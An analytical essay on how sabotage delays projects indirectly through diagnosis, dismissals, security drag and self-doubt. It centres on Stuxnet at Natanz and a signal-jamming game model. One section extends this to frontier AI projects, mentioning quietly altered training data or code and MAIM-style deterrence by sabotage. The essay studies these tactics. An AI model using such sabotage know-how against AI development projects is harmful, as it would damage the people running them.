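# How sabotage delays a project indirectly, through suspicion, security measures and mistrust

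## What does it mean for sabotage to delay a project indirectly?

Sabotage delays a project directly when people have to repair or replace what it broke, and it can also delay the project indirectly through how the people in charge react. They may lose time by stopping work to look for a cause, dismissing staff they no longer trust, adding checks and locks, or taking equipment out of service that may have been sound.

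The usual example is Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. In 2008 a computer worm developed by the United States and Israel, later named Stuxnet, began to make the plant's centrifuges fail (the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium). Sanger (2012) reports in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that word spread within the International Atomic Energy Agency that the Iranians had come to distrust their own instruments and had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. When a few machines failed, the operators shut down whole "stands" of 164 and searched every one. If three machines in a stand had broken, the operators themselves idled the other 161. Sanger's sources were anonymous officials, some of whom had taken part in the operation and so had reason to think well of it.

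The claim to test is that sabotage often causes more delay indirectly than directly. If so, an attacker can delay a project considerably with little damage, and anyone who counts only broken machines will underestimate the attack's effect. If not, the men with radios are an example of a minor delay. Sabotage may also leave the target better organised than it was before.

### Friction as a weapon

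Historians, students of intelligence and writers on cyber conflict have mostly discussed sabotage without defining it. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) compares cases from ancient Greece to present-day Russia and from workplace disputes to cyber-attacks, and concludes that sabotage is "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction, a term from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, here means the ordinary trouble that every organisation puts up with. *Sabotage and War in Cyberspace* (Rovner, 2022) gives examples such as broken machines, sick soldiers, paperwork errors and flat tyres. A saboteur adds to this trouble from the inside until people can no longer work around it.

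The definition covers acts with any degree of violence, from hiding a bomb in a machine part to misfiling documents on purpose. The misfiling clerk comes from the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), which the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency that preceded the CIA, wrote to encourage sabotage by ordinary civilians behind enemy lines. Some of the manual covers small acts of damage, and the rest covers sabotage that needs no tools, only poor decisions, slow work and a bad temper. The OSS spread selected parts by pamphlet, by radio and in person, according to the CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019), and its advice for managers included sending every question to a large committee. According to the manual, the main effect would be a "constant and tangible drag" on the enemy's war effort, through wasted materials, manpower and time. It listed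 demoralised administrators and police among secondary results "of more or less value".

Rovner and his co-authors suggest that the physical consequences of sabotage may matter less than the psychological ones, "as colleagues start to question each other's competence and loyalty". They argue that people get past ordinary friction because they trust one another and their equipment, and that when they lose that trust, the same broken part takes longer to deal with. The search for an explanation after a visible failure may find the fault, but it may also set off security measures, accusations and recriminations that do more harm than the fault did. During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal attacked British naval dockyards in the deluded belief that he had the full backing of the American envoy in Paris. Panicked British officers convinced themselves that a far bigger and better-directed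 gang was at work.

That is an argument for why the psychological effect could be the larger one, but Rovner and colleagues do not measure that effect. They built their theory from other people's case studies, and one question they leave for later research is whether victims of sabotage suffer lasting damage or learn to adapt. Rovner had already explained that measurement is hard because sabotage works through the cumulative effect of many small actions, each of which has little visible effect by itself.

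The same authors think sabotage is weak on its own. Small operations do little harm, and defenders are likely to discover one big enough to matter. Friction also builds up slowly, and an attacker who tries to speed it up runs a greater risk of exposure. A determined state replaces the faulty parts, finds other suppliers and keeps learning; Iran's total output of enriched uranium rose while Stuxnet was active. Rovner made a similar point in an interview for American University's *Constructing a 'Theory of Sabotage'*, where he suggested that sabotage may be most useful as a small-scale aid to larger policies. It can gain time for sanctions, diplomacy or an army. Indirect delay could therefore be several times the direct delay and still be small compared with the length of the project, so evidence about the ratio does not show whether the total delay is large.

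Indirect delay does not fit neatly into the distinction that Rovner and colleagues draw between sabotage and subversion. They say that subversion manipulates people into behaving as the attacker wishes, while sabotage reduces the target's capability without changing its behaviour. But indirect delay happens because the target changes its behaviour. The distinction can still hold if it is based on what the attacker needs. A subverter needs the target to make a particular decision, whereas a saboteur gains from almost any reaction that wastes time, such as purging engineers or slowly recounting spare parts.

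### Clandestine and covert

Intelligence scholars call an act clandestine if the act itself is hidden, so that the target notices nothing wrong, and covert if its sponsor is hidden or denies involvement, even when the act is in plain view. But usage varies. Rovner's 2022 essay applies "covert" to malfunctions that the victim thinks are normal, which are clandestine by the 2025 article's definition.

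The intrusion behind an act of sabotage has to be clandestine, because a defender who knew of it would change procedures before the harm built up. The sponsor usually tries to stay hidden too, though some attackers want the victim to work out who did it, to show that they can get in. The results are visible, since machines stop, but it can take the target a long time to learn why. Until then, people know that something is wrong but not that anyone is responsible, as was the case during the early failures at Natanz.

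### Where the time goes

An estimate of indirect delay needs a list of the ways in which a project can lose time. Six entries cover most of it.

| Entry | What takes the time | What brings it to an end |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Mending or replacing what the attack broke | The equipment works again |
| Diagnosis | Halting work to find out what failed and why | An explanation that people believe |
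| Loss of staff | Dismissals and resignations, then training newcomers | The newcomers become as good as the people who left |
| Security drag | Searches, permissions, sealed-off teams | Someone relaxes the rules, which may never happen |
| Requalifying suppliers | Retesting parts, or approving a new source | The parts pass |
| Work abandoned from caution | Leaving sound equipment or designs unused | Someone risks using them again |

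Of these delays, only repair is direct. Sanger's account of Natanz includes several of the others. The Iranians searched whole stands of centrifuges to diagnose the problem, and one official told him that they had "overreacted" and fired people. Images from the inspectors' cameras showed some wreckage, but also that Iran had removed centrifuges that had seemed to be running well. Iran also had reason to check its suppliers, because the CIA had slipped faulty parts and designs into its programme for years, though Sanger reports that this earlier effort had relatively little effect.

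Security drag differs from the rest because it is a rate, the fraction of a project's working speed that security measures take away. If a project needs *T* months at full speed and loses a fraction *d* of that speed, it will take *T* / (1 − *d*) months. For example, a hypothetical 24-month project would take a little under 27 months if it lost a tenth of its speed, and 30 months if it lost a fifth. Drag slows all the remaining work, whereas a repair causes a single delay, so the same new rules delay a long project far more if they are introduced near its start than near its end.

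The total delay is not simply the sum of the six entries. Engineers can rebuild one hall while investigators search another, and a halt in one part of a project adds no delay if everyone was already waiting for a different part. The total also depends on what would have happened without the attack. Some of the dismissed engineers may have been bad at their jobs, and some of the new rules may already have been on their way. A search for sabotage can even turn up a defect that nobody had noticed, and the time this saves should be subtracted from the delay. Those who hold that sabotage strengthens its target are in effect saying that such savings are large.

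### Self-doubt and suspicion

How a target reacts to sabotage depends on what it believes is happening. Self-doubt is the belief that the project's own people or designs are failing, held while the sabotage is still hidden. It leads managers to dismiss competent engineers, and engineers to redesign parts that were never at fault. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems who spent three years analysing Stuxnet, thinks the attackers wanted to cause self-doubt, though this is an inference about their intentions. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* quotes his view that the worm was meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and to make Iran's control systems "appear beyond their understanding". In *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*, Langner (2013) calls the worm's actual impact on the programme unclear, because outsiders don't know how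 many controllers it infected.

A target that expects sabotage suspects that its insiders or suppliers may be hostile, or that its equipment may be compromised. This suspicion leads to loyalty checks, arrests, sealed compartments and retested parts. Unlike self-doubt, which depends on an attack staying hidden, suspicion requires only that the target expect an attack, so it can arise when none has happened. After a train derailment in India killed 151 people in 2016, the railway minister alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan. Forensic reports then ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, and the investigators never filed a charge sheet.

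The two beliefs call for different evidence. To show that self-doubt delayed a project, researchers have to find people who blamed themselves or their designs before the attack was discovered, and show that they would not have done so over ordinary failures. That usually takes testimony or records from inside the target. An attacker's statement that the plan was to make engineers feel stupid is evidence only of the plan. Suspicion leaves more public traces, such as trials, new security offices and changed purchasing rules. Researchers can also study it in organisations that feared spies or saboteurs but never had any. However, it is hard to tell which measures were excessive, since some may have prevented a real attack.

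The two kinds of delay can be hard to separate in practice. Sanger's informants said that the failures at Natanz made the Iranians feel stupid, which is self-doubt. They also said that the operators who shut down the stands were looking for signs of sabotage, which is suspicion. Both remarks concern the period before Stuxnet became public, so the date of its exposure does not neatly divide one kind of delay from the other. Different people in the plant may have believed different things, or the same people may have changed their minds from week to week.

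### Centrifuges and AI projects

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors or to around ninety for a bomb. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a centrifuge, where a tall cylinder called a rotor spins at supersonic speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, the gas passes through a long series of them, and a plant needs thousands.

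Centrifuges are delicate. After a blackout at Natanz in April 2021, the nuclear analyst David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that operators have to slow them down gradually, because an abrupt loss of power causes vibrations that can damage the rotors or make them disintegrate. Zetter adds in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that a sudden halt also makes the gas inside solidify. Sanger describes the model that Stuxnet attacked as old and unreliable even before the attack. When machines often break down on their own, sabotage can pass for ordinary failure, and honest engineers have a plausible reason to blame themselves.

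A frontier AI project tries to build a model that matches or exceeds the best existing ones. It needs researchers and engineers, often only a few of whom understand the most important methods. It also needs a huge body of text and other data, and very large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres with their own power and cooling. During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, the chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model and the main thing a thief would want. Staff can copy data and weights, and they can usually restart an interrupted run from a saved version. They can't restore damaged chips or power equipment from a copy, just as they couldn't restore a shattered centrifuge rotor. But a copy helps only if the staff trust it, and diagnosing whether someone has quietly altered the data or code may take much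 longer than loading a backup.

Strategists have begun to ask about indirect delay in AI because of a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. If a project could repeat a spoiled training run within weeks, the strength of the threat would depend heavily on how much more time its owners would lose by reacting to the sabotage.

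## How can hidden sabotage make a project doubt itself?

The people who run a difficult project can't observe its chance of success, so they estimate it from results, such as how many machines break in a month. An attacker who secretly makes the results worse also lowers the estimate, and may persuade them to abandon a project that would have worked. In *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, the political scientists Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) model this as a game between two states. Stuxnet inspired the game, but they think it applies to any hidden act that makes a project look less promising than it is. Their other examples include Soviet peacetime sabotage of bridges, disguised as accidents, and protests that the United States allegedly staged in Latin America to make governments doubt their hold on power.

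Economists had already studied the same trick among firms. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, described a new firm that knows all about its established rival but not how profitable its own business will be. The new firm judges this by its current profit, so the rival cuts into that profit to distort the judgement.

### The rules of the game

The target runs a project whose true chance of success is *b*, but it sees only a signal of that chance. If the rival leaves the project alone, the signal equals *b*. If the rival attacks, the signal is *b* / (γ + 1), where γ (gamma) is the strength of the distortion. With γ = 1, an attack halves the signal, so a project with a 60 per cent chance of success appears to have a 30 per cent chance. Vićić and colleagues deliberately leave physical damage out of the model, so any effect of an attack must come from what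 the target believes.

Some rivals can attack using few resources, and do so. Others hold back because an attack would take more resources than it is worth. The target can't tell which kind it faces, and assigns probability *p* to a rival that does not attack. Every rival threatens sanctions, and the target then decides once whether to continue the project. If it gives up, it gains nothing and avoids the sanctions. If it continues, it loses *S* to the sanctions and gains *V* if the project succeeds. Continuing is therefore worthwhile only when the target puts its chance of success above *S* / *V*.

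An attack can mislead the target only if the target is unsure whether it is being attacked. If every rival attacked, the target would multiply each signal by γ + 1 to recover the true value. It could do the same if only attackers threatened sanctions, because the threat would reveal the attack. So rivals must threaten sanctions whether or not they attack.

Suppose the target sees a signal θ (theta). With probability *p* nobody has tampered with it, and the true chance of success is θ. With probability 1 − *p* a rival has attacked, and the true chance is (γ + 1)θ. Vićić and colleagues take the weighted average as the target's estimate:

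*p*θ + (1 − *p*)(γ + 1)θ

The target is indifferent when this estimate, multiplied by *V*, equals *S*. Solving for the signal gives the cutoff:

θ̄ = *S* / (*V*[*p* + (1 − *p*)(γ + 1)])

The target gives up when it sees a signal below θ̄. An attack divides the signal by γ + 1, so a target under attack gives up whenever its true chance of success is below (γ + 1)θ̄. The formula applies to signals up to 1 / (γ + 1). A higher signal would prove that nobody had attacked, because under attack even a project certain to succeed would produce a signal of only 1 / (γ + 1).

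### How expectation weakens an attack

Suppose the target's loss from sanctions would be 30 per cent of the value of success, so *S* / *V* = 0.3, and an attack halves the signal. If attacks were impossible, the target would give up when *b* was below 0.30. With *p* = 0.9, the square bracket in the formula is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the cutoff signal is 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27. A project under attack produces that signal when its true chance of success is about 0.55.

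| Probability *p* that the rival does not attack | Target gives up below this *b* if left alone | Target gives up below this *b* if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

A project with an even chance of success is well worth continuing, but under attack its chance appears to be 25 per cent. A target with *p* = 0.9 makes little allowance for tampering, so it raises its estimate only to 27.5 per cent and gives up. A target with *p* = 0.5 makes more allowance, raises its estimate to 37.5 per cent and carries on. At *p* = 0.1, a target under attack gives up only if its true chance is below 32 per cent, barely above the 30 per cent threshold that would apply if attacks were impossible. Hidden attacks thus create less self-doubt as targets come to expect them.

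The same allowance makes a target bolder when nobody is attacking it. At *p* = 0.5 a target that has been left alone continues any project with a chance above 0.20, though it would do better to drop those below 0.30. Rivals that never attack therefore suffer for the reputation of those that do, and Vićić and colleagues warn states against pretending to capabilities they lack. (Their paper prints the inequality between the two cutoffs the wrong way round, but the formula and the warning agree.)

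Hidden attacks can leave the total number of abandoned projects unchanged, even though an individual attacker stops more projects. This happens if *b* is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and *p* is also the true share of rivals that do not attack. At *p* = 0.5, half of all targets face no attack, and 20 per cent of them give up. The other half are attacked, and 40 per cent of them give up. The average is 30 per cent, the same as if hidden attacks did not exist, and the formula gives this average for any *p*.

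Attackers may find it hard to stop even after their attacks have become nearly useless. Let *X* be what the end or failure of the project is worth to the rival, and suppose that imposing sanctions costs the rival nothing. At *p* = 0.1, with *b* uniform, if the target expects an attack, attacking is worth about 3.7 per cent of *X* more than holding back, because the target would read an honest signal too generously. But the gain is only about 0.5 per cent of *X* compared with what the rival would get if nobody could attack. A rival whose attacks cost 2 per cent of *X* would therefore keep attacking, yet be worse off than if it had never been able to. It would like to renounce the capability publicly, but the target would have little reason to believe it.

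Propagandists can end up in the same position. In *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive*, Little describes a source that always adds three points to its rating of a politician and an audience that always subtracts three. Nobody is fooled, but if the source stopped exaggerating, the audience would think the politician worse than he is. Little calls this a "trap of expectations".

### A low signal is itself evidence of attack

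Vićić and colleagues make a mistake in how the target forms its estimate. They weight the two possibilities by *p* and 1 − *p*, the probabilities before the signal arrived, but the signal is also evidence about whether there has been an attack. If *b* is uniform and an attack halves the signal, undistorted signals are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while distorted ones all fall between 0 and 0.5. Any signal below 0.5 is then twice as likely after an attack as without one. A target that began with *p* = 0.5 should, after seeing such a signal, think an attack twice as likely as not.

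Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, makes this correction. With *b* uniform it changes the cutoff to:

θ̄ = (*S* / *V*) × [*p* + (1 − *p*)(γ + 1)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(γ + 1)²]

Vićić and colleagues call their solution a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires players to update their beliefs in this way. *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen, 1997) does apply the rule, in a similar game between firms. A potential competitor who sees modest profits considers how often they come from a small market and how often from a firm hiding a large market.

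With the correction, targets under attack give up below about 0.51 at *p* = 0.9, 0.36 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.31 at *p* = 0.1, instead of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.32. If attacks were impossible, targets would give up below 0.30. Relative to that baseline, the correction reduces the extra abandonment among targets under attack from about 25 percentage points to 21, from 10 to 6, and from 1.6 to 0.8, respectively. It also makes targets that nobody attacks slightly bolder still. The direction of the results does not depend on the uniform distribution. As long as a target thinks an attack is possible but not certain, it will underestimate its chances when it is under attack and overestimate them when it is not.

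The correction matters more when the distortion is strong. Under the original formula, a stronger distortion always helps the attacker. At *p* = 0.9, dividing the signal by four would make targets below 0.92 give up, and dividing it by ten would make all of them give up. With Bayes' rule and *b* uniform, the threshold rises to about 0.62 when the attack divides the signal by four, but falls back to 0.52 when it divides the signal by ten, because results that bad are more likely to come from sabotage than from bad engineering. Vićić and colleagues quote an anonymous participant in the Stuxnet operation who made a similar point. He thought sudden wholesale destruction would have let the Iranians work out what had happened and would not have looked like incompetence.

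They also suggest that hidden attacks can be very useful against a project that the target values highly, where sanctions alone would fail. They cite the Pakistani leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said his people would eat grass if they had to in order to get nuclear weapons. The formula gives this suggestion little support. An attack multiplies the ratio *S* / *V*, which is tiny for such a determined state. If the ratio is 0.05 and *p* is 0.9, a target whose signal an attack has halved gives up below 0.09, compared with 0.05 if attacks were impossible. Nearly all such projects would therefore go ahead, even if their leaders thought poorly of their engineers.

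### Do people correct for tampering?

Expected attacks lose their force only if targets make roughly the right allowance for them. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, tested a similar kind of reasoning on 84 students. Some played managers with a random ability from 0 to 19, which nobody knew, and could pay to add as many as 19 points of effort. Others played firms, which saw only the total and bid for the manager, although only ability was worth anything to them. Firms made roughly zero profit on average, so their estimates of ability must have been about right. They would have overpaid heavily if they had taken the totals at face value. Some bidders did pay too much, and managers took time to stop making mistakes.

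This is fair evidence that people can discount a signal when they know someone has a reason to manipulate it. But the students also knew exactly how a manager could manipulate the total and by how much. Engineers whose machines keep breaking know neither, and the target in the model has an unrealistic advantage over them because it knows γ.

Another experiment suggests that the correction can fail. In *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, an established firm could set a predatory price to make a newcomer lose money and leave the market. Newcomers stayed out by mistake even when the firm had done nothing to distort their profits. Vićić and colleagues say a target that nobody is attacking should be bolder, but these players were too timid. If project leaders behave the same way, they could keep doubting themselves even after learning that sabotage is possible.

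An attacker can also try to stay unpredictable. Vićić and colleagues represent the world after Stuxnet's exposure as one where *p* is close to zero, because everyone now knew what the United States and Israel could do. But in their game a capable rival always attacks, so a target that knows its rival can attack also knows that it has. A real target may be sure of its enemy's skill and still not know whether the enemy caused this month's failures. In some of Rasmusen's cases, the firm with a large market conceals it only part of the time, because competitors would ignore modest profits if it always did. A saboteur who struck only occasionally might likewise keep some power to create self-doubt, but would have to let many projects run undisturbed.

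Targets can defend themselves by finding other evidence. According to Little, if someone averages *n* equally good and independent reports, each report moves the conclusion by only 1/*n* of its own error. If a project has ten such measures of progress and one is distorted, its estimate shifts by only a tenth of the distortion. Repeating the same test doesn't help if the saboteur has reached the test equipment, because every reading will be wrong in the same way. The other evidence has to come from somewhere the saboteur has not reached, such as a separate laboratory that runs the same design on its own instruments.

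### From giving up to losing time

The game ends with one decision, to continue or to quit. Vićić and colleagues use the game to explain why Iran became willing to bargain over its programme, but it does not explain delay, because nothing in it takes time. A hidden attack also has no effect unless quitting would relieve the target of some burden, because the cutoff is zero when *S* is zero. Sanctions are one such burden, but even a project that faces no sanctions ties up money and staff it could use elsewhere.

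The game can also be used to estimate delay if it is applied to one part of the project. Let *b* be the chance that a design will work, and let *S* be what the project would save by dropping it. Giving up then means scrapping the design and starting another, which delays the project by the time the replacement takes. Suppose that a replacement takes twelve months, and keep *S* / *V* at 0.3, γ at 1 and *b* uniform. With Bayes' rule and *p* = 0.9, a target scraps about 51 per cent of its designs if attacked and 25 per cent if left alone, so the attack adds an expected delay of three months. At *p* = 0.1 the shares are 31 and 15 per cent, and the expected delay is a little under two months. Nearly all of that smaller delay comes from scrapping designs with a chance below 0.30, which the target would have done better to drop anyway. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that expecting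 an attack does more to protect good designs than to reduce delay.

If the sabotage continues in secret, the replacement design will also look bad, and the engineers may start on a third. The delay from redesign therefore depends on how long the sabotage stays hidden, whereas the game allows only one signal.

To diagnose a problem, a project must also have the option to pause and investigate. Pausing makes sense when the answer might change the decision and is worth more than the wait. Estimating the delay requires knowing how long a search takes and how likely it is to find the tampering. If the attacker has also falsified the instrument readings, a search may take months and end with the wrong explanation.

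To explain dismissals, we must also assume that managers blame particular people. In the game, the true chance *b* stays the same whatever the target believes. In a real project, sacking competent engineers lowers *b* until their replacements have learned the work, so a false signal can become partly true. Vićić and colleagues describe how leaders may lose faith in their experts, or move from suspecting incompetence to suspecting disloyalty, but their equations include neither reaction.

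A full account of delay would also have to include physical damage. In a game where nothing breaks, all the harm comes from the target's beliefs by assumption, so the game can't show that indirect delay is larger than direct delay. *Shadow Wars of Weapons Acquisition*, by Setter and Markovich, models the more material side of the contest, in which states use sabotage, military strikes and interference with supplies to deny an enemy new weapons. Damage and beliefs would need to be studied together, because the wreckage helps the target guess the cause.

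Finally, a target that stops blaming itself may start looking for saboteurs, which also takes time. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a project loses six months if it blames its own engineers and two if it looks for saboteurs, and that its expected delay is the average of the two, weighted by how likely it thinks each explanation is. With the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a low signal, the expected delay falls from about 5.3 months at *p* = 0.9 to 2.2 at *p* = 0.1. If the search takes six months and blaming the engineers takes two, the delay rises from 2.7 months to 5.8. Whether expecting sabotage reduces the delay therefore depends on how disruptive the target's suspicion is, which the game does not include.

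## How much of Stuxnet's delay came from Iran's own reaction?

Olympic Games, the American and Israeli operation that produced Stuxnet, broke centrifuges at Natanz and misled the people who ran them. Inspectors' counts, taken every few months, suggest that Iran switched off many more centrifuges than it lost and left others spinning empty. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of this was repair and how much was caution, so it is hard to compare the direct and indirect delay. Most of the evidence that managers overreacted comes from the attackers.

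### How the worm misled the operators

Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that up to ten per cent of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a year. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) adds that Iran often ran the machines below their design speed to keep them from breaking.

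Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes how the plant coped with faulty centrifuges. Iran linked 164 centrifuges into each cascade, the unit that Sanger's informants called a stand. When a machine began to vibrate, valves closed to isolate it, and engineers replaced it while the rest of the cascade kept running. The isolated machine appeared as a grey dot on the control-room screen. Grey dots appear even in official photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit, and Langner suspects that Iran was rather proud of them.

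Stuxnet's early version attacked this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves, so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out. The rising pressure strained the rotors. The code monitored the machines and stopped before they failed all at once, so a rotor would tend to break early but not necessarily during an attack. If the attackers had let the pressure rise until the gas solidified, they could have destroyed hundreds of machines at once, but Langner thinks Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) gives a similar reading. It dates this version to late 2007 and notes that the code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a group, which could have damaged many centrifuges without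 making the operators suspicious.

In 2009 the attackers switched to changing the rotors' speed. The new version sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 revolutions a minute towards 84,600 for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. As a rotor slows down and speeds up, it passes through certain speeds at which it shakes and can break. Langner found that Stuxnet played recorded readings to the control room only during the pressure attack, although in most accounts it did so during the speed attacks too. The speed attack suspended the controller's ordinary program, so a screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed.

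The centrifuges were already prone to breaking, so the operators therefore saw more breakages than usual, with nothing on their screens to explain them. According to Sanger, no two of the early attacks were exactly alike, and one of their designers expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The formal model of self-doubt describes this situation. American intercepts from the time reportedly showed that the Iranians were mystified. But the deception was not perfect. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

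### How many centrifuges Iran lost

Albright and colleagues worked out from the IAEA's quarterly reports that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The number installed had just peaked at 8,692, so Iran replaced a little over a tenth of them. Most of the visible trouble was in A26, the second of three modules of 18 cascades each.

| Date of count | A26 cascades enriching | Under vacuum, usually spinning, but without uranium | Switched off |
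|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Albright and colleagues inferred that 1,000 centrifuges had broken because Iran replaced them; inspectors did not see them break. But Sanger reports that Iran also removed machines that had seemed to be working well, so some of the 1,000 may have been sound centrifuges that engineers no longer trusted. If so, part of the usual figure for direct damage comes from Iran's reaction. Some of the machines would also have failed without sabotage. At a failure rate of ten per cent a year, over 200 of 8,692 machines would fail in three months, or somewhat fewer if idle machines last longer.

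Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the loss but did not claim to have proved it. Iran might have made or assembled the A26 machines badly, though that would not explain why they took so long to fail. The worm targets particular models of frequency converter (the power supplies that set a centrifuge's speed), and the Institute could not confirm that the plant used them. But the top speed in the code is almost exactly the speed at which an IR-1 rotor flies apart, which would be a strange coincidence if the attackers had been aiming at something else.

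Sanger gives a later date, writing that nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning stopped working in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the worm was discovered. The inspectors' counts show no such loss. Between May and August, the number of cascades enriching uranium across the whole plant fell from 24 to 23, and the number switched off in the two working modules rose from five to seven. Either Sanger's sources misdated the earlier loss, or Iran got the machines running again before the inspectors next counted them.

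### What the Iranians did about it

The stories of Iran's overreaction come from very few people. One anonymous participant told Sanger about the stands that operators shut down. One official mentioned the dismissals in a single sentence, without saying how many people lost their jobs, when, or what work they did. The story about the men with radios was a rumour inside the IAEA. The images from the agency's cameras are better evidence, because neither the attackers nor Iran supplied them, but they show only which machines Iran took away, not why.

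Later accounts often repeat the same reporting. Sanger himself repeated it in a radio interview, which Michigan Public published as *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) writes that managers at Natanz were convinced that human error had caused the damage, citing Sanger's book. Aanonsen also warns that the public record of Olympic Games depends on opaque and selectively available sources.

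The informants had reasons to exaggerate. American officials had brought Israel into the operation partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran, which meant convincing the Israelis that the sabotage was working. Langner remarks that some high-ranking officials seemed eager to take the credit. These motives don't make the story false, and Sanger also quotes sceptics inside the government. Iran's leaders, however, had reason to play down the damage. Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the country's atomic energy organisation, claimed that Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm.

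The Institute's evidence is independent of both sides' statements. In February 2011 it reported, as quoted in the Iran Times, that Iran had responded to the attack mainly by shutting down many cascades for months, which had probably limited further damage. The centrifuge counts are consistent with this, since the 11 cascades that were off in January 2010 held 1,804 centrifuges, about 800 more than Iran replaced. Five of the 18 cascades were still off in May, and six were off in August.

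Closing the whole cascade would have been wasteful if the failures were ordinary, because the protection system allowed operators to isolate one bad centrifuge and keep the other 163 working, but it was a sensible response to Stuxnet. In Langner's analysis of the speed attack, a single infected controller drove all 164 machines, and the pressure attack could reach six cascades through one controller. If three rotors had broken, the other 161 had probably been under the same strain. The operators may not have known this, but their response was more justified than the official who called it an overreaction suggested.

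The dismissals are also hard to connect with the shutdowns that inspectors recorded. In Sanger's account, the dismissals and the closed stands came during the early attacks, apparently before George W. Bush left office in January 2009. The cascades in A26 went offline about a year later. Iran may have reacted the same way both times, but the dismissals can't simply be counted toward the later delay.

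It is also unclear how hard Iran looked for the cause. A member of the country's computer emergency response team told Langner that in 2010 the team ran no tests of its own and followed his group's published findings. If the engineers at Natanz did the same, foreign researchers saved them many months of diagnosis.

### How long was the delay?

The longest estimates come from the American government and from Langner. Sanger reports that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. A confidential study circulated among the US national laboratories put it at one to two years, the *New York Times* reported in November 2011. Langner estimates two years. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013), which draws on inspection reports, the Institute's analyses and Sanger's reporting, concludes that the effect was much smaller. In a passage that the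 Cato Institute quotes, it says the worm "at best" temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that Iran may even have benefited.

These writers disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures | What it compares Iran with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | 18 months to 2 years | Progress towards being able to build a weapon | Iran without the operation, by an unpublished method |
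| National laboratories | 1 to 2 years | Nuclear progress | Iran without the worm, by an unpublished method |
| Langner | 2 years | Setback to the programme | Iran without the worm, with no calculation given |
| Institute, 2011 | Some delay in 2010, with no total | Cascades in use, growth of the plant, stock of enriched uranium | The growth Iran would otherwise have managed |
| Lindsay | A temporary slow-down at best | Rate of enrichment | The rate Iran would otherwise have kept up |
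| Barzashka | Possibly a gain | Centrifuges, output and level of enrichment | Iran before the attack, and an Iran that had not found its weak points |

The delay is hard to find in Iran's output of enriched uranium. Output rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while A26 was failing, and stayed at the higher level for months. The Institute concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The plant's performance could still have been getting worse. Albright and colleagues note that its output was far below what the machines should have achieved, and that in the months after February Iran used more uranium gas for each kilogram of product.

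The official estimate is about weapons, which involve more than output, so it could include the loss of better centrifuges that Iranian engineers would have designed if they hadn't been chasing faults in the old ones. In his radio interview, Sanger said we will never know whether Iran would have built such machines. Losing them might justify a large estimate, but this uncertainty means no one can check it.

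Langner thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have set Iran back by more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet, because Iran could already mass-produce the IR-1. It was running about 4,000 machines in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 ready to bring into use. If losing about 1,000 machines delayed Iran as much as losing all 4,000 would have, most of the delay must have come from confusion, caution and wasted effort rather than from replacing machines. This is the best case for a large indirect delay at Natanz, but it depends on the two-year figure, for which Langner gives no calculation. In the same essay, he says that Stuxnet's effects are easier to see in American military strategy than in Iranian enrichment.

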